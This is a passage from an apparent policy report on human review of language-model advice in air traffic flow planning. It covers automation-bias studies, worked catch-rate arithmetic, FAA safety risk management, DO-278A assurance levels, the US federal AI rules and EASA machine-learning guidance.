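Planners usually have more time than controllers, which should make wrong advice easier to catch. A traffic manager who gets a suggestion at 11 a.m. for a storm at 3 p.m. can check the forecast, phone the airport or ask a colleague. But planners get poorer feedback, so it is hard for them to learn how far to trust a tool. A controller sees within minutes whether two aircraft passed safely, whereas when a ground delay program goes badly, the cause may be the wrong rate or just unlucky weather.

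The findings on style may apply to language models too. A model that works from an office's old programs will tend to suggest plans that look like the office's own. If people accept familiar-looking advice more readily, they may approve a rate that was right for years but doesn't suit today's runway closure. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that advice can match someone's style without being good, and that matching it can reproduce human errors.

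People also have little reason to question advice that matches their own plan. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), a preliminary study, found that controllers were less likely to seek an explanation when the advice agreed with their own approach. Skipping the explanation saves time, but it leaves shared mistakes unexamined. For example, if a manager and a model both rely on the same out-of-date notice, their agreement will seem to confirm that the plan is sound.

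Omissions are probably harder to catch in a text summary than in the output of a conflict aid. If the aid misses a pair of aircraft, the controller can still see them on the radar display, which doesn't show a reroute that a summary leaves out. Nobody has measured this difference with traffic managers.

### Language models and the doctors who checked them

No published experiment appears to have measured how often controllers or traffic managers catch errors in a language model's advice. Recent European trials have tested other kinds of assistance. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a session on conflict advice, and ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes one on trust in explainable AI in remote towers. When Ghazanfari and colleagues tested nine models, an expert marked the models'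 radio replies, but nobody used them in their work. Giving the models a worked transcript brought the wording of eight of the nine closer to the real controller's, but their marks from the automated judge did not improve, so a reviewer who relies on how professional a reply sounds could be misled.

The closest evidence on professionals who check language model output comes from medicine. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

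Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). These scores are averages over all six cases, though only three included flawed recommendations. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in those three, the unadjusted gap there was about 23 points.

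The trial's abstract attributes the gap to automation bias, but part of it may have another cause. The comparison group received correct advice rather than none, which may have raised its score. A doctor who ignored flawed advice and then made her own mistake would also lower the score of the group given that advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a more precise measure from earlier research, which counts the cases where someone changes a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. It also cites a meta-analysis of medical decision aids in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26%.

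*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job, so traffic managers might do better than the general literature suggests. However, the doctors in Pakistan were also doing a familiar kind of task, and their scores were markedly lower when the advice was wrong.

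The doctors' work and the test conditions differ from those in a traffic management office. Most people would be wary of a tool that is wrong half the time, but they have less reason to stay alert when it is wrong once in fifty. However, a traffic manager works with colleagues who may object, and the doctors' written test cases involved no real patients.

### When an explanation helps

The argument for explaining automated advice is that people can't judge it without knowing what it depends on. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two software agents run a simulated sector and commented aloud. The display showed which other aircraft each agent treated as relevant to a decision. One agent treated an aircraft catching up with a slower one as a concern, but the controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is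 basically nothing". They could identify the misjudgement because the display showed a fact they knew how to assess. The sessions were informal and the controllers only observed, so they don't show how many errors people would catch while working.

Evidence from other fields suggests that explanations do not reliably help people judge AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance. This is a particular concern with language models, because the reason they give may not be the one that led to the answer.

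Much of the disagreement is explained by how hard the advice is to check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Suppose a model recommends 34 arrivals an hour at Newark "because the wind rules out the second runway". The manager can compare that with the wind reading and the runway plan in a few seconds. If the model instead writes "because today resembles earlier windy days", she would have to search the archive, which is the work the tool was supposed to save her. She will probably accept or ignore the second explanation without testing the advice.

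Explanations also take time to read. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié and Kebir (2026) held workshops with expert controllers to work out how selective explanations should be. Their interface gives brief reasons for the action the assistant proposes.

### The arithmetic of review

Consider a planning tool that makes 200 suggestions a day, of which 2% are wrong. A reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones.

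200 × 0.02 = 4 wrong suggestions a day

4 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.8 that get through

That is about 290 a year. Most may be harmless, such as a reroute that wastes five minutes, but a few could send too much traffic into a busy sector.

The reviewer will also reject some correct suggestions. If she rejects 5% of the 196 correct suggestions each day, that is almost ten, compared with the 3.2 wrong ones she catches, so three out of four of her rejections are mistakes. When colleagues point this out, she may start to reject fewer suggestions. She will then probably make fewer of these mistakes, but also catch a smaller share of the wrong suggestions.

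If a second reviewer independently catches 80% of the wrong suggestions the first one missed, only 0.16 a day get through, or about one every six days. As with SMART's three offices, though, the reviews may not be independent if both people look at the same screen.

Suppose that half of the 0.8 errors she misses each day can't be detected from the screen, perhaps because a runway closure never reached the tool. He can't catch those either. The other 0.4 are visible, but he trusts her and properly checks only half of the suggestions, which contain 0.2 of those errors. He catches 80% of those, or 0.16 a day, and the remaining 0.64 get through. That is a quarter of the 0.64 errors a day he would catch according to the simple calculation.

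She may also relax because she knows he is there. If her own catch rate drops from 80% to 70%, she misses 1.2 errors a day, of which 0.8 are visible on the screen. He catches 0.32 of those.

| Arrangement | Wrong suggestions that get through each day |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.80 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.16 |
| Same screen, and the second trusts the first | 0.64 |
| Same screen, and each relies on the other | 0.88 |

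In the last row, two reviewers do worse than one, although the figures are only illustrative. A second reviewer is more useful if he looks at different information or forms his own view before seeing the first reviewer's.

### What a reviewer needs

The first requirement is enough time. At three minutes each, 200 suggestions take ten hours, so one person can't check them all in an eight-hour shift. At 12.5 minutes each, the time the doctors in Pakistan had per case, they would take about 42 hours. An office without enough staff needs fewer suggestions, or a rule for which ones get a full check. More time does not guarantee better checking, and *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

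*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people working with AI suggestions on an annotation task were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If a traffic manager can accept a reroute with one click but must write a paragraph and phone the Command Center to refuse it, the design pushes her towards accepting it, especially when she is busy.

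She also needs information that doesn't come from the tool, because she can't find a fault in its data by studying its output. She can get this from the sector monitor, the original notice or a phone call to the tower. A language tool that queries a database, like the alternative design for ChatATC, can help too. *ChatMET* (Warnier, 2025) describes such a prototype for past weather records. For a question about turbulence warnings over Bordeaux yesterday, its database request lists the type of warning, the area, and the start and end times, so a user who sees the request can check that "yesterday" became the right date. Warnier says the design effectively eliminates invented data, but the model still writes the sentence around the figures, so the display should show the figures separately.

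A second opinion from other models may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial doesn't show which of the two additions helped. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, so the signal could be green for a wrong answer.

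Staff need to know who can refuse a recommendation before a disagreement arises. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses air traffic control as an example and lets the controller accept, override or modify a recommendation. Supervisors decide whether to switch the system on or off. A planning office also needs a rule for suggestions that nobody has reviewed. If they lapse, the office loses some efficiency on a busy afternoon, but if they take effect automatically, review stops when the workload peaks. Staff must also feel free to use their authority, and the unproven claims of retaliation at the FAA raise the concern that they may not.

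Reviewers must be able to do the work themselves. The controllers in these experiments had learned to solve conflicts by hand, but a traffic manager who joins an office where software drafts every program may never learn to sense what rate is plausible, and an experienced one may slowly lose that sense. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who had fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. Such people would struggle to notice their own decline. Regular practice without the tool would help, such as planning for a simulated storm by hand twice a year. The office could compare the results over time and would have people ready to take over if the tool failed.

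Practice can also be part of normal work. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice when they must decide before seeing it. A traffic manager could write down a start time and an arrival rate before looking at the tool's suggestion. This takes longer, so an office might do it for only one program in ten. The office could also use these records to count how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the tool's suggestion.

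Without such experiments, most offices would have only a log of acceptances and overrides. The log should include what the reviewer could see at the time, how long the review took and what happened afterwards. Even a good log does not identify wrong suggestions that nobody noticed. An office can estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting some in simulated suggestions, or in live ones if software blocks the errors before they take effect. Measuring a catch rate of 80% to within ten percentage points would take about 60 planted errors. At one a day, the test would take two months and raise the number of wrong suggestions only from four a day to five.

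## US rules for approving and monitoring a planning tool

The *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) requires the FAA to estimate the risk of a change that could affect safety. The Air Traffic Organization, the FAA branch that runs air traffic services, issued the manual in July 2026. Its rules cover procedures, airspace and equipment, so a language model goes through the same process as a new radar. For a planning tool, the risk estimate depends heavily on how often people catch its mistakes, so a measured catch rate would be useful for this estimate as well as for training reviewers.

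### Does the tool count as a change?

The "change proponent", the person or office that wants the change, first decides whether it could affect the safe provision of air traffic management, or of communication, navigation and surveillance services. If the answer is no, the manual requires neither a safety analysis nor a written record. An office that sincerely believes its new chatbot is "not safety-critical" could therefore stop at this first step and leave no record for anyone to check.

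The process also depends on someone proposing a change. A traffic manager who starts pasting notices into a public chatbot is changing how the plan is made, but may not see this as a change to the airspace system.

If the change could affect safety, the proponent must describe it and the system around it, then consider whether the change could create a hazard or increase an existing risk. If it could do neither, a short signed document giving the reasons is enough. Riskier or more complex changes go to a panel, which might include traffic managers, controllers, software engineers, human factors specialists and union representatives.

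The FAA lists changes that commonly need a panel, including new systems used in air traffic control and new functions in decision support tools. The list also includes trials and prototypes that run in live operations, so calling a tool a trial does not exempt it.

Facilities have a lighter procedure for some local changes. A small group, which can work by email, describes the system and looks for hazards, and any one member who sees a possible hazard can require a full panel. But the procedure excludes new or modified equipment and systems, so a facility couldn't use it to install a planning assistant.

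### Rating severity and likelihood

The panel has five steps: describe the system, identify the hazards, analyse the risk, assess it and treat it. A risk combines the severity of a harmful effect with its likelihood. The panel rates severity first, using criteria that look like this for aircraft in flight:

| Severity | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Little or no effect on services | A traffic conflict with no immediate threat |
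| Minor | Someone must act, but has ample time | Aircraft closer than normal but over 500 feet apart |
| Major | Someone must act promptly, but an accident never becomes imminent | Aircraft 100 to 500 feet apart |
| Hazardous | An accident is imminent without immediate action | Aircraft less than 100 feet apart, or a collision without deaths |
| Catastrophic | An accident with at least one death | A fatal collision |

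Likelihood is the expected number of harmful effects divided by the number of flights or hours in which they could happen. The manual tells panels to use operating hours for a new or modified system. Per million hours, its categories are:

| Likelihood | Effects per million hours |
|---|---|
| Frequent | 1,000 or more |
| Probable | 10 to 1,000 |
| Remote | 0.1 to 10 |
| Extremely remote | 0.001 to 0.1 |
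| Extremely improbable | Less than 0.001 |

A matrix assigns each pair of ratings a low, medium or high risk. The FAA cannot introduce a change with a high risk until it reduces the risk to medium or low.

Extra workload for controllers is hard to place on the severity scale. One of the FAA's examples is a failure of the automatic coordination between facilities, which makes controllers' work more complex. The failure is rated minimal, the lowest category, in light or normal traffic if it has no other consequence, but minor in heavy traffic, because aircraft may come closer together than normal. A panel that considers only how busy the controllers are could therefore rate an overloaded sector as minimal, although France counts such an overload as a safety issue in itself. To justify a higher rating, the panel has to work out how the overload could affect aircraft.

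### A planning assistant that undercounts arrivals

Suppose a language model uses flight lists, reroutes and notices for 30 airports to estimate the arrivals in each busy hour. One stormy afternoon, it misses a reroute and reports 40 arrivals when 48 are coming. The traffic manager accepts the figure and doesn't change the plan, so the controllers get eight more aircraft than planned.

The panel would record the hazard (a plan based on too few arrivals), its cause (the overlooked reroute), the conditions (a busy hour in bad weather) and the possible effects. In this example the panel considers a minor effect, in which aircraft come closer than normal but stay more than 500 feet apart, and a major one, in which they come within 100 to 500 feet of each other.

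All the rates that follow are invented. In a million busy hours, the assistant badly understates demand 20,000 times. The sector monitor, which counts flight plans, fails to give a useful warning in one of every ten such hours. Of the overloads that remain, one in 100 has the minor effect and one in 10,000 has the major effect. With the monitor as the only defence before the controllers, the rate of major effects is

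1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.2 per million hours

which is remote. If the traffic manager also catches 80% of the assistant's errors, the rate falls to 0.04, which is extremely remote.

| Defences credited | Minor effects per million hours | Major effects per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers only | 200 (probable) | 2 (remote) |
| Sector monitor | 20 (probable) | 0.2 (remote) |
| Monitor, and a review that catches 40% | 12 (probable) | 0.12 (remote) |
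| Monitor, and a review that catches 80% | 4 (remote) | 0.04 (extremely remote) |

With these figures, human review improves the rating only if it catches more than half of the errors. A panel that writes "a human makes the final decision" without stating what share of errors the reviewer catches hasn't shown which row applies.

The manual counts a defence as a control only if it is already part of the operating system and has "demonstrated effectiveness". The sector monitor could qualify if the panel has data on how well it works against this hazard. A new check of a new assistant's output has no record, so it shouldn't count as a control. The panel can instead include it as a "safety requirement", a planned measure that lowers the predicted risk once it is in place.

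The panel would therefore rate the initial risk without the review and the predicted remaining risk with it. Noticing what a fluent summary leaves out is a different task from checking a forecast on a familiar display. This weakens the argument a proponent could make that the review is an existing control because traffic managers have always checked forecasts. A test with planted errors would be better evidence, and 60 errors would be enough to show that a catch rate near 80% is above the 50% needed here.

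The FAA also ranks defences. Designing the risk out comes first, followed by adding a safety device, providing a warning, and finally relying on procedures and training, which include human review. A better design would have ordinary software count the arrivals and leave the model to write the explanation. Otherwise, the software could block any summary whose total differs from its own count, or at least highlight the difference. With any of these, the result would depend less on a busy person's attention.

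Defences that share a weakness should get less credit in a risk assessment. If the rerouted flights are also missing from the flight plans in half of the assistant's errors, the monitor cannot warn about those errors, and it misses 55% of all errors instead of 10%. Even with a review that catches 80%, the rate of major effects rises to 0.22 per million hours, which returns it to the "remote" likelihood category. The manual calls a single fault that disables several components a common cause failure. If such a failure could have a catastrophic effect, the risk is high however improbable the effect is.

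The result also depends on the denominator. At 40 arrivals an hour, 0.2 major effects per million hours is one per 200 million arrivals, so counting per arrival would move the result from remote to extremely remote. Including quiet night hours, when the error couldn't cause an overload, would also make the tool look safer. The manual has an alternative table based on calendar time, but it is only for changes that affect all operations in a domain, such as every en route flight, and not for a tool at 30 airports. Using that table would also make the tool look safer, because it classes anything rarer than once in 30 years as extremely improbable. Ten busy hours a day at 30 airports make 109,500 hours a year, so the major effect would occur about once in 46 years.

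### Who signs, and what happens if the prediction is wrong

The organisation affected by a change must accept the risk it creates. A suitable manager signs to confirm that they understand the predicted risk, the required safety measures and the monitoring plan. For a tool used at 30 airports, the FAA can accept the risk nationally, but a facility that has extra hazards or can't apply all the measures must do its own assessment and accept the risk locally. The supplier cannot accept the risk on the Air Traffic Organization's behalf.

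Approving the safety document is separate from accepting the risk or authorising the tool's use. The person who approves the document confirms that the analysis followed the rules and that its findings are complete and accurate.

A separate FAA office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, must approve the measures for reducing any initial risk rated high. If a panel wrongly counts human review as an existing control, it could rate a high initial risk as medium, and the proposal could miss that independent check.

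After launch, the FAA has to compare the predicted risk with what happens. It tells panels to set measurable targets and to use less severe events or warning signs instead of the worst outcome. This suits the planning assistant, because waiting 46 years for a near miss is impractical. A sensible target would be that the assistant badly understates demand in no more than 2% of busy hours. Ten days at 30 airports would provide 3,000 busy hours, and a 2% error rate would produce about 60 errors. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for 90 errors, but a single storm can cause many at once, so the FAA should also look at a longer period.

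To meet that target, the FAA must record the assistant's original figure and actual arrivals. If no such data exist, the panel should make collecting them one of the safety requirements. The FAA should also record whether the manager changed the plan, since that affects the comparison. In the dispute over SMART's validation, Bedford could have answered the congressman who asked him for benchmarks if targets had been set in advance.

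If the tool misses its target, the manager who accepted the risk can reconvene the panel or accept the higher risk as the new prediction. Accepting the higher risk makes sense if the original estimate was slightly too optimistic, but an organisation could also do so to loosen the target after a poor result. Either choice requires a revised document and new signatures, which would at least record who approved the change.

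The FAA can also order an independent operational assessment of selected systems before they enter regular service. FAA safety staff independent of the office introducing the system evaluate it in an operational setting, looking at issues chosen in advance. For a planning assistant, one issue could be whether traffic managers notice an omitted reroute during a busy shift.

### Why software assurance levels ask little of a planning tool

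The safety assessment also affects how much evidence the FAA needs about the software itself. DO-278A, a 2011 standard from the US aviation standards body RTCA, covers ground software for air traffic management, communication, navigation and surveillance. Its six assurance levels range from AL1, for software whose failure could contribute to the worst accidents, to AL6, for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

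Lower assurance levels require much less evidence. DO-178C, the related standard for software on aircraft, has 71 objectives at its top level, 26 at the level that corresponds to AL5, and none at the lowest. At AL5, developers test the software mainly against its high-level requirements. At AL3, they must also show that their tests ran every statement in the code. At AL1, they must meet the much stricter requirement of showing that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

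This scale reserves effort for software that could do real harm. It suits a planning tool less well if the tool's low rating depends on people catching its errors. The FAA would then ask for little evidence about the software because people review its output, but with so little evidence, the reviewers would need to be more careful.

A higher level wouldn't solve the problem for a language model, because the standard relies on tracing code to requirements. If the requirement is "warn the manager when expected arrivals exceed capacity", an engineer can point to the line of code that compares the two numbers, then test it with 39, 40 and 41 arrivals against a capacity of 40. No such line exists for a language model required to "mention every reroute that adds arrivals", because its answer comes from its trained weights, and nobody can pick out the ones that carry out this requirement.

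The code that runs the model is still traceable, and a few questions might run all of it. But the same code runs whether the model mentions a reroute or leaves it out, so even complete code coverage provides almost no evidence about omissions. That evidence has to come from tests on many realistic cases. DO-278A remains useful for the ordinary software around the model, including a program that counts arrivals and checks the model's figure.

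### The FAA's 2024 roadmap

The FAA has acknowledged that existing methods don't cover AI. *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024) reports that an advisory committee recommended in 2022 that the agency start work on AI assurance. The FAA hired a chief scientist for the subject that June and began writing a plan in May 2023. In July 2024 it released the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a 31-page "living document". Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance says UAS could help shape policy* reports that the FAA believed the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI. The roadmap sets out principles and priorities for developing one.

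The Air Current reports that the roadmap has seven guiding principles, which favour introducing AI gradually and treating it as a tool, not a human. The roadmap also distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use. An ordinary language model is the first kind, although its supplier can still replace it.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* describes the roadmap as covering both airborne and ground systems. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA expected its next step to be a policy statement, towards the end of 2024, telling outside applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early. Such a statement would help the FAA question equipment makers, but it wouldn't set out how the Air Traffic Organization should test a tool that it buys for its own traffic managers.

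Part of the technical method is supposed to come from a joint US-European standard for machine learning in aviation. The 2026 safety manual sets out the working procedure for the FAA's own tools. Its examples of changes include decision support tools but no separate category for AI, so each panel has to decide what evidence to require for a language model.

### The White House rules on high-impact AI

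Federal agencies must also follow government-wide rules on AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued the main ones in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. A tool that meets this definition is high-impact even if a human oversees it.

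The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of traffic control systems. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular use if it documents why that use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact.

Whether an air traffic planning tool is high-impact depends on how people use it. There is a strong case that an assistant is high-impact if it supplies the arrival figure for the day's plan, since an undercount can overload controllers and the manager may have no other figure. The FAA could argue that flow management is not a safety-critical function and that the manager considers several sources. That argument is more convincing when ChatATC is used to search the archive, because a traffic manager normally wouldn't base today's rate on one past program. It becomes weaker if staff begin to copy rates from the archive into new plans.

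A high-impact tool must meet these minimum requirements:

- Testing before deployment under conditions that reflect real use. If the supplier won't share the model or its data, the agency must test it in another way, for example by submitting questions and examining the answers.
- A written impact assessment that covers the purpose, expected benefits, data quality and possible harm, and includes an independent review.
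- Continued monitoring, including for changes to the system or its use.
- Training for the people who operate it, and enough human oversight to intervene.
- A fail-safe where practicable, consultation with users, and a way to appeal for people whom a decision harms.

The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt these practices and required them to stop any high-impact use that didn't comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver, and pilot projects of limited scale and duration are exempt. A three-month trial at one airport could qualify as a limited pilot, but a tool used at all 22 en route centers would be much harder to describe that way.

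Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. How the Transportation Department classifies a tool such as SMART in that inventory determines which of these duties apply. A listing doesn't prove that a tool is safe, and a "not high-impact" label needs the same scrutiny as a "not safety-critical" label.

The White House rules partly make up for a weakness in the FAA's process, which lets a panel approve a tool based on a plausible estimate and verify the estimate afterwards. The memorandum requires testing before a high-impact tool goes into use, but has no equivalent of the manual's numerical scale for likelihood. An agency could use one set of tests for both if they measure how often the tool understates demand and how often people notice.

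### When the model, prompt or documents change

A language model tool can change without anyone installing new software at the FAA. The supplier may replace the model, an analyst may rewrite the prompt, or a clerk may add to its document store. The manual has no specific rule for these cases, but its general rules apply. Any change that could affect the assumptions, hazards, causes or estimated risk requires a revised safety document and new signatures. If someone alters or removes a required safety measure once the tool is in normal operation, the FAA must do a new risk assessment.

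The FAA considers a modification unlikely to need a new assessment if it brings a system into line with its original specification and that specification has already been assessed. If the specification only requires the tool to "summarise expected demand", a supplier could claim this exception for every new model, even one that omits twice as many reroutes as the last. A measured limit in the specification, such as no more than 2% serious understatements on an agreed test, would prevent this.

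These rules suggest the following triggers for a planning assistant:

| Change | First check | When to reopen the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| New notices of a familiar type | Confirm that the search can find them | Errors exceed the monitoring target |
| A new type of document, or a new way of splitting documents | Repeat the tests of search and omissions | The tool misses conditions, dates or reroutes that it used to find |
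| A new prompt | Repeat the full set of past cases | Any safety-related error becomes more common, or the tool gains a new task |
| A new model | Repeat the past cases and the test of human reviewers | Before live use, unless the original assessment covered such replacements and the results stay within its limits |
| Less human review, or a different reviewer | Compare the new arrangement with the one assessed | Always, if the review was a required safety measure |

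Prompt changes belong on the list even when the new wording looks harmless. ChatATC stopped giving exact dates after its designers changed the instructions to make its answers tidier. A new model calls for another test of the managers who review its output, because it may write more persuasively. If it makes the same number of errors but managers catch 40% of them instead of 80%, three times as many get through.

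The set of past cases has to be large enough to show a difference between the old and new models. If the old model seriously understates demand in 2% of hours and the new one in 4%, the expected numbers of errors on 300 past hours are 6 and 12, and a standard statistical test would miss the deterioration about one time in three. On 1,000 hours, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, and the test would nearly always detect it. The cases should include plenty of storms and runway closures, because the tool matters most on those days and quiet hours would show little about how it performs then.

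These triggers work only if the FAA knows that the model has changed. The contract should fix the version, require notice of updates and allow the FAA to keep the old model while it tests the new one. The FAA could also ask the model the same few dozen questions every day to look for unannounced changes. This test would miss a gradual decline but could reveal an abrupt one, such as the loss of every date from the model's answers. Traffic managers would then have to plan without the assistant until the FAA found the cause, so the original assessment should include a tested way of doing so.

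## European rules for AI that advises air traffic staff

A European air traffic provider that bought the same planning assistant would have to follow Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which covers changes to air traffic services, whatever technology they use. It would also have to prepare for the AI-specific requirements that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, is still working on.

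*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02), a concept paper EASA published in March 2024, is the fullest guide to those requirements. It isn't binding, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval. It covers safety-related uses of machine learning, including air traffic equipment that helps people gather information or make decisions. A provider that believes its chatbot has nothing to do with safety could therefore ignore it, much as an FAA office could skip the safety analysis.

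### Grading AI by who decides

EASA grades an AI system by how it divides work and authority with its user. Authority means being able to decide without the other's approval. Issue 02 describes Levels 1 to 3. EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 in a paper for the heads of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

| Level | What the AI does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not affected |
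| 1A | Gathers, organises or analyses information for the user | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose what to do | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions, and may make decisions, under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares a changing set of tasks with the user | Partial, but the user can intervene in every action |
| 3A | Decides and acts alone unless an alert brings in the user | Limited |
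| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

Suppose a provider has tools built on language models. One searches past traffic restrictions, so that a traffic manager can ask what happened the last time fog closed a runway. It belongs at Level 1A because it finds and organises information. Another summarises NOTAMs and is also at Level 1A, even if it ranks them, because EASA counts sorting incoming information as 1A.

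The third tool suggests routes around a storm. It belongs at 1B because the manager uses it to choose a course of action. A single suggestion is enough for 1B, as in EASA's example of a person who validates or amends a suggested radio frequency. If the tool also filed the route after the manager accepted it, it would probably move to 2A. Issue 02 is not entirely consistent here, since a note allows some automatic action at Level 1, but applicants in doubt should assume the higher level.

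A tool's level depends on everything it can do, including rarely used functions. If the search assistant gained a button suggesting today's arrival rate, the whole tool would become 1B. ChatATC would also become 1B if it offered traffic managers ideas for the current plan, as Li hopes. But a 1A search tool stays at 1A even if a manager uses it for planning advice by copying an old rate from it into today's program.

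An AI system's EASA level does not measure how dangerous its errors could be. EASA puts predictions at level 1A, so a forecast of 38 flights in a sector ranks below a suggestion to reroute one of them, although an error in the forecast could affect more aircraft. One of the planning-related examples in Issue 02 is a predictive tool that estimates climb and descent rates to improve forecasts of where a flight will be and when. If the tool underestimates an aircraft's climb rate, planning software may count the flight in the wrong sector.

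EASA deals with danger separately, through assurance levels based on what a failure could cause. The European software levels for air traffic management run from SWAL 1, the most demanding, to SWAL 4. EASA will at first accept no machine learning at SWAL 1 or 2, or at the top three levels of DO-278A. For models trained by unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, it will start with SWAL 4 or the equivalent AL5. These limits allow many planning tools, provided the safety assessment supports a less demanding level.

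### What a provider would have to show

The provider starts by describing the users, their tasks and how they will work with the tool, including when it performs badly. This description must define the operational domain, which is the set of conditions in which the tool is meant to work. For the NOTAM summariser, the domain might be English notices in the standard format for 40 named airports. The developer then defines a more detailed domain for the model and uses it to select training and test data.

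Software can easily reject a notice for the wrong airport, but detecting a notice whose content differs from anything in the tests, such as an unusual closure for volcanic ash, is much harder. EASA acknowledges that monitoring the limits of the domain can be much more complicated for language than for simple data. When a notice falls outside the domain, the tool should alert the planner, who then needs to work from the original notice. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation (2026)*, which includes work from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains and proposes a standard way to set them out in tables.

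The domain also limits where people can use the tool. In EASA's example, a conflict-resolution model approved for one control centre may need separate approval for another, even within the same organisation. The provider would have to examine what differs at the second centre, collect data to cover those differences and repeat many of the tests. Under this approach, expanding a tool such as SMART from Washington to the whole country would require evidence from the new regions.

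Evidence about the model itself comes under "learning assurance". Because nobody can trace a trained model's answers to lines of code, the developer has to show that the training data are correct and representative, and that the model works on cases it has never seen. In simplified form:

error in use = error on the training data + generalisation gap

The gap is the loss of accuracy on new cases. If the summariser omits something important from 0.8% of the notices in its training data and the gap is 0.7 percentage points, the provider should plan for such omissions in about 1.5% of new notices.

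EASA warns that these error rates are averages. An error rate of 1.5% across 1,000 notices might mean nine mistakes in 950 routine notices and six in 50 airspace closures, which is a 12% error rate for the closures. EASA wants developers to look for areas where errors are unusually common and consider restricting the tool or changing its design. The provider might show airspace notices only in their original form.

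EASA distinguishes uncertainty caused by too little training data, such as too few examples of airspace closures, from uncertainty caused by flaws in the data, such as ambiguous notices or typing errors. It does so because more data helps much less with the second kind, some of which remains however much the developer adds. The provider then has to limit the effects of that remaining uncertainty elsewhere in the system.

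Explanations have to suit the person who needs them. A traffic manager could use a link to the line of text announcing a runway closure, while an engineer investigating a mistake would want the model version, the prompt and any retrieved documents. EASA also requires explanations to be reliable, but a language model's explanation of its own output may not be.

At Level 1 the user makes every decision, but EASA says in its September 2026 paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The experiments on automation bias show why a formal right to reject advice doesn't answer that question. Issue 02 also tells applicants to involve user representatives in planning, design and testing, and to document this. The American controllers' union said it had no part in the design or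 testing of SMART.

EASA's latest thinking is to ease the requirements for tools used by approved organisations if someone fully and independently verifies the output. Such a tool may not need its own formal qualification. A tool whose output people rely on without that verification should be qualified at a level that matches the risk.

The route adviser could benefit from this more easily than the NOTAM summariser. Ordinary software can check a suggested route against closed airspace and expected traffic, even if finding the route was difficult. The planner would have to read all the original notices to verify a summary fully. If she reads only the summary and opens an occasional link, she is relying on the tool.

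Before launch, the provider must also decide what data to record and set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. Like the FAA's monitoring rules, this would make it harder to choose a standard after seeing the results.

### Draft guidance ahead of draft rules

Issue 02 mentions large language models (LLMs) but leaves them for later guidance. It covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. An LLM is hard to place in one of these categories because developers first train it to predict text and then often use reinforcement learning to improve its answers.

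In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step in a longer rulemaking task. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI to a later extension. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, but its September list of recent work doesn't include one.

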